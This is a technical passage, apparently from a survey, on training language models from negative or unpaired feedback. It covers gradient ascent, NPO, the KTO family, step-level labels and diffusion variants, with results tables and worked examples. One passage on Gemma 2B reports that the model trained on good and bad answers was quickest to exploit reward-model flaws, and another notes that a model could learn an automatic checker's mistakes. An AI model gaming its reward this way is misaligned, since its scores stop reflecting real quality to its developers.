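Crowdworkers preferred the text from the model with both penalties in 82% of comparisons with the ordinary model, and perplexity rose only slightly.

This method stays stable because its penalty can't fall below zero and the penalty's gradient vanishes as the unwanted token becomes unlikely. Training also keeps raising the probability of correct tokens, so the method isn't really negative-only.

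The penalty doesn't carry over well to whole answers. A long answer might have a probability of e^(−100), and −log(1 − e^(−100)) is so close to zero that it gives almost no gradient. Methods for whole answers therefore lower the log-probability instead, which has no lower bound.

### Why pushing down is less safe than pushing up

Gradient ascent, the simplest negative-only method, reverses SFT by minimizing log π(y|x) on bad answers. SFT raises the log-probability of good text, which can't go above zero, and its gradient fades as the probability approaches one. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, and halving an answer's probability lowers it by 0.69 whether the answer starts at 10% or at one in a billion. Training therefore keeps changing the parameters long after the model has stopped writing the answer, and those changes also affect all the model's other text.

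The loss also doesn't specify which answers should gain the probability that bad answers lose. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 0.6, a nonsense answer 0.3 and a good answer 0.1. Removing the bad answer and dividing the other two probabilities by their total of 0.4 raises the good answer to 0.25, but it also raises the nonsense answer to 0.75.

Gradient ascent can do even worse than this. A language model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Each step of gradient ascent lowers the bad answer's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. The nonsense answer's logit thus rises three times as fast as the good answer's, and the gap between them widens. If the three logits can move freely, many small steps give:

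| Bad | Nonsense | Good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The good answer gains a little probability at first but ends up less likely than it was at the start. The numbers would differ in a real model, whose answers share parameters, but training on the bad answer alone wouldn't favor the good answer over nonsense.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed a collapse of this kind in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, the model's general usefulness fell to zero, and its output turned into gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varied unpredictably between tasks, and in the smallest task it was the sixth gradient step.

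### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer:

NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −β r )

This is the binary cross-entropy that BCO applies to undesirable answers, without the reward shift and multiplied by 2/β. To see how hard it pushes, rewrite it as (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βr)) and take the derivative with respect to r:

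weight = (2/β) · β · σ(βr) = 2σ(βr)

At the start r is 0, so the weight is 2σ(0) = 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to 2σ(−2), or about 0.24, once r reaches −20. The table compares this with KTO's weight for undesirable answers, scaled to start at 1 and with z0 set to 0.

| Implied reward r | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
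| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −60 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

A smaller β delays the fading, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, but it approaches zero only as r goes to negative infinity, so NPO slows the fall in r without stopping it. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Each tenfold increase in steps under NPO therefore adds roughly the same distance.

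NPO doesn't control where the freed probability goes. Its gradient is the gradient of log π(y|x) times a weight, so in the three-answer example it follows the same path as gradient ascent, but more slowly. The strongest version in Zhang and colleagues' experiments therefore adds a retain loss, which is SFT on text the model should keep.

They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They first trained a Llama-2-7B-chat model on all of the invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one trained without those authors (p > 0.05).

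Several methods passed when the model had to forget 1% of the data. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness, and it was also the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. It also passed at 50% and 90% after the researchers raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 and 12, respectively. The results are averages over five runs, with each method measured at the epoch where forgetting was best.

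The retain loss improved forgetting as well as usefulness, up to a weight of about 2 in the 10% task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

After NPO with a retain loss, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. That is the right result for unlearning, because a model that had never seen those authors would also guess. In preference training, however, a user who pressed thumbs-down on a wrong answer would just get another wrong answer. The experiments show that NPO can remove an answer without breaking the model, but they don't show that a better answer replaces it.

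### Comparing bad answers with the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, discard the good answers for a different reason. They found that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some are toxic. DPO would make those toxic answers more likely. But if the preferred answers are simply dropped from DPO, training only lowers the probability of the rejected ones, which they say leads to catastrophic unlearning.

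Their method, distributional dispreference optimization, fills the gap with several answers that the model writes itself. Leaving aside some differences in the reference models, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · average r of the model's own answers − α · r of the bad answer )

where α is a separate scaling factor for the bad answer. The model's own answers supply the baseline that a preferred answer gives in a pair. If training lowers the bad answer and leaves the others alone, the gap widens and the loss falls. If it lowers all of them together by the same scaled amount, the loss doesn't improve. The comparison therefore discourages the general damage that NPO's loss can't detect. Averaging over several answers also limits the harm when one of them happens to be bad.

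The reference for the model's own answers is a more harmful model, such as the one before safety training, while the reference for the bad answer is a more helpful one, such as the model from the previous epoch. The model's own answers therefore score higher when the current model assigns them a higher probability than the harmful reference does.

This baseline is only as good as the answers in it. In the three-answer example, nonsense would appear in the model's samples three times as often as the good answer, so training would preserve the nonsense too. Duan and colleagues improve the samples by adding instructions to the prompt, including moral ones. These instructions give the method some information about what a good answer looks like, even though no person labels any answer as good.

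They trained the model Alpaca on about 14,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, using only the rejected answers as human feedback. They report that this made the model less harmful than recent alternative methods did, with comparable writing quality, and that training was faster and more stable. The drawback is that the model has to generate new answers, which NPO doesn't require.

### Why the negative term needs an anchor

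Researchers at Google DeepMind derived a similar safeguard from probability theory. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, use expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between constructing a target distribution and fitting a model to it. Their target is the reference model's distribution with each answer weighted by its chance of being good:

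target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x, y) / Z

Here Z is the reference model's overall share of good answers. Fitting the model means maximizing the average of log π(y|x) over this target distribution. With labelled good answers, this is ordinary imitation and needs no further term.

To use bad answers instead, replace P(good) with 1 − P(bad). Apart from the constant factor 1/Z, the quantity to maximize becomes

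average of log π over all reference answers − average of P(bad) · log π over reference answers

The second part pushes bad answers down. The first part rewards the model for still being able to write what the reference model writes, and apart from a constant it equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the KL penalty in the usual objective averages over the trained model's. If a share b of the reference model's answers are bad, dividing by b gives

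objective = −(average of log π over bad answers) − (1/b) · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The same formula thus produces both the KL term and the push on bad answers. Since b can't exceed 1, the KL term's weight should be at least 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one adjustable weight for all prompts. They call it β, but it is separate from the β that scales the implied reward.

In the three-answer example b is 0.6, so the right weight is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The objective is then

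−log π(bad) + 1.67 · [ 0.6 log π(bad) + 0.3 log π(nonsense) + 0.1 log π(good) ]

The two terms for the bad answer cancel, leaving 0.5 log π(nonsense) + 0.17 log π(good). The best solution divides the probability in proportion to those factors. Other weights give different results:

| Anchor weight | Bad | Nonsense | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no optimum: falls without limit | | |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
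| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the anchor is too weak, the objective keeps improving as the bad answer's probability approaches zero, just as in gradient ascent. A strong enough anchor gives training a definite end point and keeps the remaining answers in their original proportions. This is better than the 95% nonsense that results without an anchor, but it can't make the good answer more likely than the nonsense one. Duan and colleagues' comparison with the model's own answers has a similar effect, because raising the likelihood of samples from earlier versions of the model keeps it close to those versions.

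The experiments fit this theory well. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues labelled two of every four sampled actions good and two bad, then varied the anchor weight from 0 to 2. Training on good actions alone worked at every weight, but training on bad actions alone worked properly only with a weight above 1 and could collapse quickly without any anchor. The formula gives a weight of 2 when half the actions are bad, and they also used 2 by default for negative-only training.

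The same pattern appeared with the language model Gemma 2B. For each of 500,000 prompts, the model wrote four answers, a reward model ranked them, and the bottom two were labeled bad. Training on the bad answers alone raised the reward, as long as the anchor weight was above 1. Training on both good and bad answers raised it faster, but the resulting model was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge dropped partway through training.

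A robot-stacking experiment shows how useful bad examples can be when good ones are rare. The dataset had 140,000 recorded episodes, and a learned value function labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Plain imitation copied all the episodes.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of everything | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Good actions and imitation | 26 |
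| Bad actions and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Here the model learned from the bad labels which parts of the data not to copy, and it learned the rest of its behavior by imitation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in natural settings.

The Gemma result also doesn't carry over directly to thumbs-down data. In that experiment, an answer was labelled bad because it ranked below other answers to the same prompt, so the labels already contained a baseline for each prompt. A thumbs-down may only mean that the prompt was hard. The method also needs a good estimate of the KL term. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute it exactly at each token, which requires the full next-token distributions of both models rather than only the probability of the labelled answer.

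### KTO with only undesirable answers

Formally, the KTO loss also works without desirable answers. Its loss for an undesirable answer can't fall below zero, so KTO avoids pushing the answer's probability down endlessly, as gradient ascent does.

The reference point z0 adds little here. It is estimated from mismatched answers, which are all bad too, so it drops to zero if training makes such answers less likely in general. KTO then compares each answer's probability only with that answer's probability under the reference model, as NPO does. The two methods also weaken their updates at similar rates as a bad answer becomes less likely. They differ when a bad answer has become more likely since the start of training. At r = 20 and β = 0.1, NPO pushes 1.76 times as hard as at the start, while KTO pushes only 0.42 times as hard.

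There is little direct evidence about how well learning only from bad examples works. In the closest preference experiment, Guo and colleagues kept only 1% of the desirable answers, which hurt KTO far more than losing the undesirable ones. Zhang and colleagues tested KTO on TOFU, with and without a retain loss. Like the other alternatives to NPO, it failed to reach meaningful forgetting when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the data.

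The learning rate probably matters even more than usual. The push against a bad answer fades only when that answer has become unlikely, and a few large steps can damage other text before that happens. At β = 0.1, Hugging Face's general limit of 1e-6 is therefore a safer starting point than the higher rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for training with both labels. It also makes sense to track the log-probability of some ordinary good text during training, because KTO's loss doesn't measure it.

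### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The strongest results for negative-only training come from math problems. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had a model attempt each problem eight times and used a program to check the answers. They then trained one version only on its correct solutions and another only on its wrong ones. The training data came from the current model throughout, rather than from a fixed dataset.

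The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in the given number of attempts. PPO and GRPO train on both correct and wrong solutions.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
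| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

With a single attempt per problem on MATH, training only on wrong solutions came within a point of the best method. It also kept the full range of problems that the untrained model could solve in 256 attempts, while training only on correct solutions lost nearly six points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this loss to reduced diversity, because repeatedly rewarding the same solutions makes other valid ones less likely. The gains from training only on wrong solutions are less certain at 256 attempts, where it led the untrained model by two problems on AIME and had no lead on MATH.

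This method has no reference model, and Zhu and colleagues found that it worked better without a KL penalty. Sampling from the current model provides some of the protection that other methods get from a reference model. A solution that the model writes 1% of the time makes up about 1% of its samples, so as the model stops making a mistake, the mistake disappears from the training data. With a fixed dataset, the model trains on the same bad answer every epoch, even after it has stopped writing it.

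With fresh samples, the checker also labels the model's new mistakes. In the three-answer example, removing the bad answer leaves a model that writes nonsense 75% of the time. Training on a fixed dataset ends there, but a checker that labels fresh samples soon marks the nonsense as wrong too, and removing it leaves only the good answer. This requires a checker that can label every new sample, which a log of past user ratings can't do.

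The gradient also gives some protection to tokens that are almost certain, such as those required by grammar. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a wrong solution lowers the logit of each of its tokens by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.25 for a token at 50% but about 0.01 for one at 99%, so almost certain tokens hardly change even when they appear in wrong solutions. The logits of the alternative tokens at each position rise in proportion to their current probabilities, as they do under gradient ascent. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it moves probability towards tokens that are already plausible under the model.

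Whether it is an advantage depends on the model. If the good answer in the example had started at 0.3 and the nonsense one at 0.1, removing the bad answer would have left the good one at 0.75. Before training, the Qwen model solved 63% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 88% within eight, so a correct solution was often among its next choices. A second experiment also suggests the ability was already there. Qwen3-4B has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. After training on wrong solutions, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems with thinking mode off, close to the 94.5% it reached with thinking mode on before training.

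Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics and so a favourable setting for negative-only training. Even so, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps on wrong solutions alone. Adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the usual weight prevented this decline and gave 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256.

Most later work tries to make the negative signal more selective. *AGPO* (2026), which covers verifiable reasoning and search advertising at the Chinese retailer JD, says negative training strictly preserves the original model's abilities. That claim is too strong given the decline Zhu and colleagues observed, and *AGPO* also says that training only on wrong solutions has limitations.

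A wrong solution often contains many correct steps, and lowering the probability of the whole solution penalizes those too. *ResRL* (2026) tries to avoid this by comparing the model's internal representations of wrong and correct solutions. It removes the part of the wrong solution's representation that correct solutions share and uses the rest to set the strength of the penalty. The method is no longer negative-only because it needs correct solutions for comparison.

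The choice of wrong solutions also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and uses them as negative examples. It cites Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that near misses teach a model much more than random errors. But near misses also share the most with correct solutions, so lowering the probability of the whole answer risks the most damage with these examples.

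## Labels on sentences and reasoning steps, and KTO for diffusion models

Training on a single label for a whole wrong solution makes its correct steps less likely along with the faulty ones. One remedy is to label individual sentences or reasoning steps. KTO suits this because it needs only one label per item, whereas a paired loss would require someone to produce a second version of each step that follows the same earlier text.

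### One label for each part

Because an answer's probability is a product over its parts, the implied rewards of the parts add up to that of the answer. If s_i is part i of an answer with n parts, then

r_i = log [ π(s_i | x, earlier parts) / π_ref(s_i | x, earlier parts) ]

r(x, y) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

The loss for a part is the KTO loss with r_i in place of r. It treats the part as an answer, and the original prompt plus the earlier parts as its prompt:

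good part: loss = λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β_part (r_i − z_part) ) ]

bad part: loss = λ_U · σ( β_part (r_i − z_part) )

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) applies KTO to individual sentences in long factual answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo splits each sentence into separate claims, writes search queries for them and judges whether passages from Wikipedia support each claim. A sentence is labelled good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. FactAlign averages the loss over an answer's sentences, doubles it and adds the ordinary KTO loss for the whole answer. The label for the whole answer depends on a score, f1@100, that rewards both accuracy and having about 100 claims.

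*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does the same for steps in mathematical solutions. A program compares the final answer with the known one, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges each step, given the reference solution. The total loss again adds a KTO loss for the whole solution to one for the steps.

Step-KTO defines a separate reference point for steps, the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's distributions over the next step. FactAlign keeps KTO's reference point without defining a version for sentences. A value computed on whole answers would be too high for single sentences, since an answer that drifts 5 nats from the reference model over ten sentences drifts only 0.5 nats per sentence on average.

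Neither baseline removes the prompt offset, which now also depends on the position in the answer. A first step that restates the problem nearly always gets a good label, while a step that needs a clever idea often gets a bad one.

The effect of labeling individual parts depends on the settings. For a bad answer with ten parts, nine of them good, the table shows the push on each part's log-probability at the first training step. The values are calculated from the published formulas with all class weights at 1, β = 0.1 for whole answers and for the steps in Step-KTO, and FactAlign's β of 0.5 for sentences.

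| | KTO alone | Step-KTO | FactAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good part of the bad answer | −0.025 | −0.0225 | 0 |
| Bad part of the bad answer | −0.025 | −0.0275 | −0.050 |

In FactAlign, the two losses cancel on the good sentences, so only the bad one becomes less likely. Step-KTO still pushes down the probability of the good steps at 90% of the usual strength, because its formula averages the step loss over all ten steps. Giving the step loss a larger β or weight would reduce this effect.

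### What the finer labels add

The clearest evidence for sentence labels comes from a single round of FactAlign training on the small model Gemma-2B. Before training, Wikipedia supported 77.4% of the model's claims. Training with labels on whole answers alone lowered this to 73.3%, while training with sentence labels as well raised it to 78.4%. The f1@100 score was 77.1 with sentence labels and 73.1 without them.

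Two more rounds, each with newly written answers, raised the f1@100 score to 86.5, from 61.7 before training. Most of that gain came from longer answers, which grew from an average of 67 claims to 135. The supported share reached only 79.6%, so unsupported claims also rose, from about 15 to 28 per answer. Llama-3-8B, which already wrote long answers, improved in a more useful way. Its supported share rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer.

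Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds, sampling eight new solutions per problem in each round. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, except in the last column, which gives the share of correctly answered MATH-500 problems where another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found a faulty step in the solution.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | Faulty step despite correct answer |
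|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.4 | 35.0 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
| KTO | 60.6 | 35.0 | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| Step-KTO | 63.2 | 47.5 | 16.7 | 19.9 |

Step labels added 2.6 points on MATH-500, or 13 problems out of 500. The larger lead on AMC23 is five problems out of 40. With two 70-billion-parameter models, the MATH-500 gains over KTO were 1.0 point or less. Labels on final answers alone produced most of the drop in faulty steps, so step labels improved reasoning only slightly more, and they require judging every step.

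### Weighting tokens by the kind of reasoning

*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps one good-or-bad label for the whole output but changes how much each token counts. It studies a failure in which a model finds the right answer while reasoning and then gives a different one. The training data has 4,830 good examples, where Qwen3-8B answered correctly only with thinking mode on, and 2,143 bad ones, where it answered correctly only with thinking mode off. A program checks the answers by matching text.

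GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model sort each segment of reasoning into 15 kinds, such as retrieval, backtracking and self-verification, and GPT-5 settles disagreements. The method then estimates how often each kind follows another. A token's weight is

w = rate of this transition in examples with the same label / rate in all examples

with limits at 0.37 and 2.72. The implied reward becomes

r = sum over reasoning tokens of w · log(π/π_ref) + log(π/π_ref) of the final answer

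The baseline is KTO's usual z0, estimated with a moving average. Suppose one kind of reasoning follows another 10% of the time in good examples and 30% of the time in bad ones. The overall rate is about 16%, so tokens in that transition get a weight of about 0.6 in good examples and 1.9 in bad ones. Training then concentrates on the transitions that distinguish bad reasoning from good.

On the question-answering test NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B scored 34.1% before training, 35.5% after KTO and 37.3% after MR-Align. The share of misleading cases, where the reasoning and final answer disagreed as described above, fell from 9.9% before training to 8.7% after KTO and 7.2% after MR-Align. SFT did better than MR-Align on long factual answers, scoring 85.0 on LongFact against 83.3. MR-Align adds little knowledge. Accuracy barely changed on questions where both the reasoning and the answer had been wrong,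 while giving the untrained model web search results raised its NQ-Open score to 62.8%.

MR-Align was sensitive to class weights. With a weight of 1.5 on bad examples, the weighted ratio of good to bad was 1.5, at the upper end of the range KTO's developers recommend. Raising the weight to 2.0 kept the ratio within that range but cut the NQ-Open score to 31.7%, below the untrained model's. The token weights may be partly responsible. Because good examples make up 69% of the data, the overall rates stay close to the rates in good examples. Token weights in good examples can therefore rarely exceed about 1.4, while those in bad examples can reach the limit of 2.72.

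### When the checker is wrong

Automatic checkers make mistakes, and finer labels give them more chances to do so. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, FactAlign's rule gives a bad label to 23% of true sentences with five claims but only 5% of those with one. The errors therefore favour sentences with fewer claims.

Consistent labeling mistakes are worse than random ones, which mostly weaken KTO's training signal. FactAlign's copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2021, so a true claim about a later event usually counts as unsupported. Huang and Chen say that their labels mean "supported by Wikipedia" and not "true". They also evaluate the finished model with a similar checker, so a model that had learned the checker's repeated mistakes would still score well. They saw occasional instability with the sentence loss and suspect it arose because few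 answers in the training mix had sentence labels.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a program checking math answers can reject a correct one because of its format. KTO then trains the model to make the whole solution less likely. A step judge that relies on a reference solution may also reject a valid step that follows a different method, although Lin and colleagues don't require steps to copy the reference.

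MR-Align is less exposed to errors in its most detailed labels. If GPT-4o mistakes one kind of reasoning for another, the token's weight changes within fixed limits, but the direction of training stays the same. That direction depends on a text match on the final answer, so a correct answer in unexpected words can still get a good example labeled bad.

### Image generators

All the methods so far need the exact probability of an output, which diffusion models don't provide. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each stage until a picture appears. The picture's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, and there are too many paths to add up.

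Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, avoid this sum by applying KTO to one randomly chosen stage at a time. Their method is Diffusion-KTO. If u_t is the partly cleaned image with t stages left, the quantities are

r_t = log [ π(u_(t−1) | u_t, x) / π_ref(u_(t−1) | u_t, x) ]

liked image: value = σ( β r_t − Q )

disliked image: value = σ( Q − β r_t )

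The baseline Q is β times a reference point estimated from mismatched examples, as in KTO. Every stage gets the finished image's label, so the loss is applied to individual stages without information about which one caused a flaw such as a misshapen hand.

The method can learn from single likes and dislikes, but the experiment took its labels from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of comparisons between images. An image counted as liked if a user had preferred it at least once, which gave 237,530 liked images and 690,538 disliked ones. Li and colleagues then drew liked images 80% of the time, giving them four times the total weight of disliked images. For text, KTO's developers recommend a ratio of at most 1.5.

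Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-KTO and collected 300 judgments from crowdworkers. The workers preferred its images to the original model's 75% of the time, and to those from Diffusion-DPO, a paired method, 69% of the time. Automatic scores were less consistent. Diffusion-KTO's win rate against Diffusion-DPO was 78.4% using the scoring model ImageReward but only 51.6% using HPS v2. Li and colleagues used the released Diffusion-DPO model instead of training their own, so differences in training could explain part of Diffusion-KTO's lead.

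### Diffusion models for text

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA, which fill in a fully masked text over several rounds, have the same problem with exact probabilities. Jindal and colleagues replace the log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that is never above it, and call the method ELBO-KTO. For an answer of L tokens, the program hides m of them at random and computes

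B(y|x) = average over random masks of (L/m) · sum of log p(hidden token | visible tokens, x)

The implied reward becomes B for the trained model minus B for the reference model. The difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound, so the estimated reward can be too high or too low.

The estimates are also noisy. Suppose the program hides 20 tokens of a 100-token answer and their log-probabilities add up to −30. The estimate is then −150, but another mask might give −130. If the two models used different masks, this noise could hide a real difference of 3 nats. Jindal and colleagues therefore use the same masks for both models, so most of the noise cancels in the subtraction. They also average the estimates from four or eight masks per answer, and vary the number of hidden tokens from mask to mask.

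Estimating KTO's z0 would require still more masks. ELBO-KTO instead uses the average estimated reward of the batch's answers as its baseline. This average needs no extra masks and, unlike z0, can be negative. Jindal and colleagues prove that, among baselines shared by the whole batch, this one minimizes the sampling noise in the centred rewards. The proof doesn't address differences between prompts. The baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points over having none, depending on the settings. This effect was much larger than that of z0 in the original KTO ablations.

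After unpaired training, LLaDA-8B-Instruct had win rates against the original model of 65.9% on the dataset kto-mix-14k and 62.3% on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the rates were 63.8% and 62.2%. For comparison, the datasets' own desirable answers won 70.1% and 61.6% of the time. LLaDA-1.5, trained on about 350,000 pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3%, but Jindal and colleagues caution that its training data was different. The results show that unpaired training improves this model, but not how it compares with paired training on the same data.

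### Fixed data against online reinforcement learning

When a checker can label any new answer, a model can be trained with online reinforcement learning instead of on a fixed dataset. This is now the main way to train models for reasoning, but it is slow because the model has to generate text throughout training.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can learn from a fixed dataset. Each model wrote eight solutions to every training problem in the MATH dataset, and each solution was labeled by whether its final answer was correct. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics tests. FPA is the paper's own method.

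| Model | Before training | KTO | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 46.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.3 | 30.9 |

Oh and colleagues attribute the limits of offline training to the steps that correct and wrong solutions share. Under a simple offline method, the probabilities of both kinds of solution fell, and accuracy eventually dropped sharply. Some methods weaken the training penalty on a wrong solution only after it has become unlikely, which may be too late to protect the shared steps.

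FPA acts earlier by forecasting where training is heading. It sets each solution's weight by its probability under

forecast ∝ π^(1+k) · π_ref^(−k)

where k controls how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next tokens 50% each, and training has moved them to 40% and 60%. With k = 2, the forecast is 23% and 77%. The weight of a wrong solution containing the first token therefore shrinks before its actual probability has fallen that far. Labelling individual steps doesn't make this unnecessary, since FPA also beat DPO on data with step-level preferences.

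On Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data. DAPO, a strong online method related to GRPO, needed about 17 hours on the same hardware to reach similar accuracy. This result doesn't apply to KTO, which Oh and colleagues didn't include in the timing comparison. In their main tests, KTO scored 67.6% on MATH500 with the same model, so standard KTO probably scores several points lower than online training with the same checker.

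Collecting new answers between rounds is a compromise between training on a fixed set of answers and training fully online. Lin and colleagues' KTO model improved from 56.2% to 60.6% on MATH-500 between the first and third rounds, though part of that gain may come from the additional training. Huang and Chen found that training repeatedly on the same answers made their model worse, while training on new answers improved it. Liu and colleagues used the humanline variant of GRPO to match fully online training in mathematics while drawing new answers far less often.

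## Unpaired against paired training

Online training needs a checker that can label any new answer. A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs can train on the pairs with DPO, or split each pair into two single labels and train on those with KTO.

How much a developer loses by giving up pairs depends on whether the two methods get the same pairs, the same number of answers or the same labelling budget. If both train on the same pairs, split into single labels for KTO, the result mainly shows the difference between the loss functions. If both get the same number of answers, the unpaired method can spread them over more prompts. With the same labelling budget, it may also get more labels, since judging one answer takes less work than judging two. Almost all published results use the same pairs, but the budget matters more to a company deciding which data to collect.

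### The same pairs, split

Ethayarajh and colleagues reran their test of human-aware losses with KTO on the same Pythia and Llama models, which have 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size, as judged by GPT-4. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

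Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. With DPO alone, they gave much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. This is probably because KTO directly raises the probability of good answers, as SFT does, while DPO only widens the gap between two answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues separately tested KTO with only desirable answers. At β = 0.01 it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, close to SFT's 29.7.

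Skipping SFT may save little data, however. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight preference methods, including DPO. SFT on only 5–10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations was enough for the methods to reach at least 95% of their score with the full dataset.

KTO's largest published lead comes from the Zephyr model and UltraFeedback data that Ethayarajh and colleagues also used for their ablations:

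| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO, all answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO scores 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. If the test had 200 questions, as seems likely from the scores, the gap is 27 questions, more than chance would usually produce. Both methods ran at DPO's usual learning rate, so the rate didn't favour KTO.

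But DPO was unusually weak in this experiment, raising the average by only 0.2 points and lowering the BBH score. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 6.7% to 23.4%. The models differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but part of KTO's lead may come from a poor DPO run.

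Ethayarajh and colleagues compared answers from Mistral-7B models trained with KTO and DPO with the answers in the OpenAssistant dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO had a win rate of 0.652 and DPO 0.600, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals. Human raters preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's in 72.9% of comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each model. That difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

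### Independent tests

The clearest contrary result comes from Jung and colleagues, whose KTO models gained only about half as much as their DPO models on Anthropic-HH. They trained both at a learning rate of 1e-6, which was twice DPO's usual rate but well below the one recommended for KTO, so it probably suited DPO better. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because KTO had done well at an even lower rate in its developers' own tests.

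In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of comparison data by training models on 1% and 10% of UltraFeedback. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, first corrected for length and then raw, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Model | Pairs | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 611 | 17.0 / 12.8 | 16.4 / 14.9 |
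| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6,113 | 18.0 / 13.6 | 18.8 / 16.4 |
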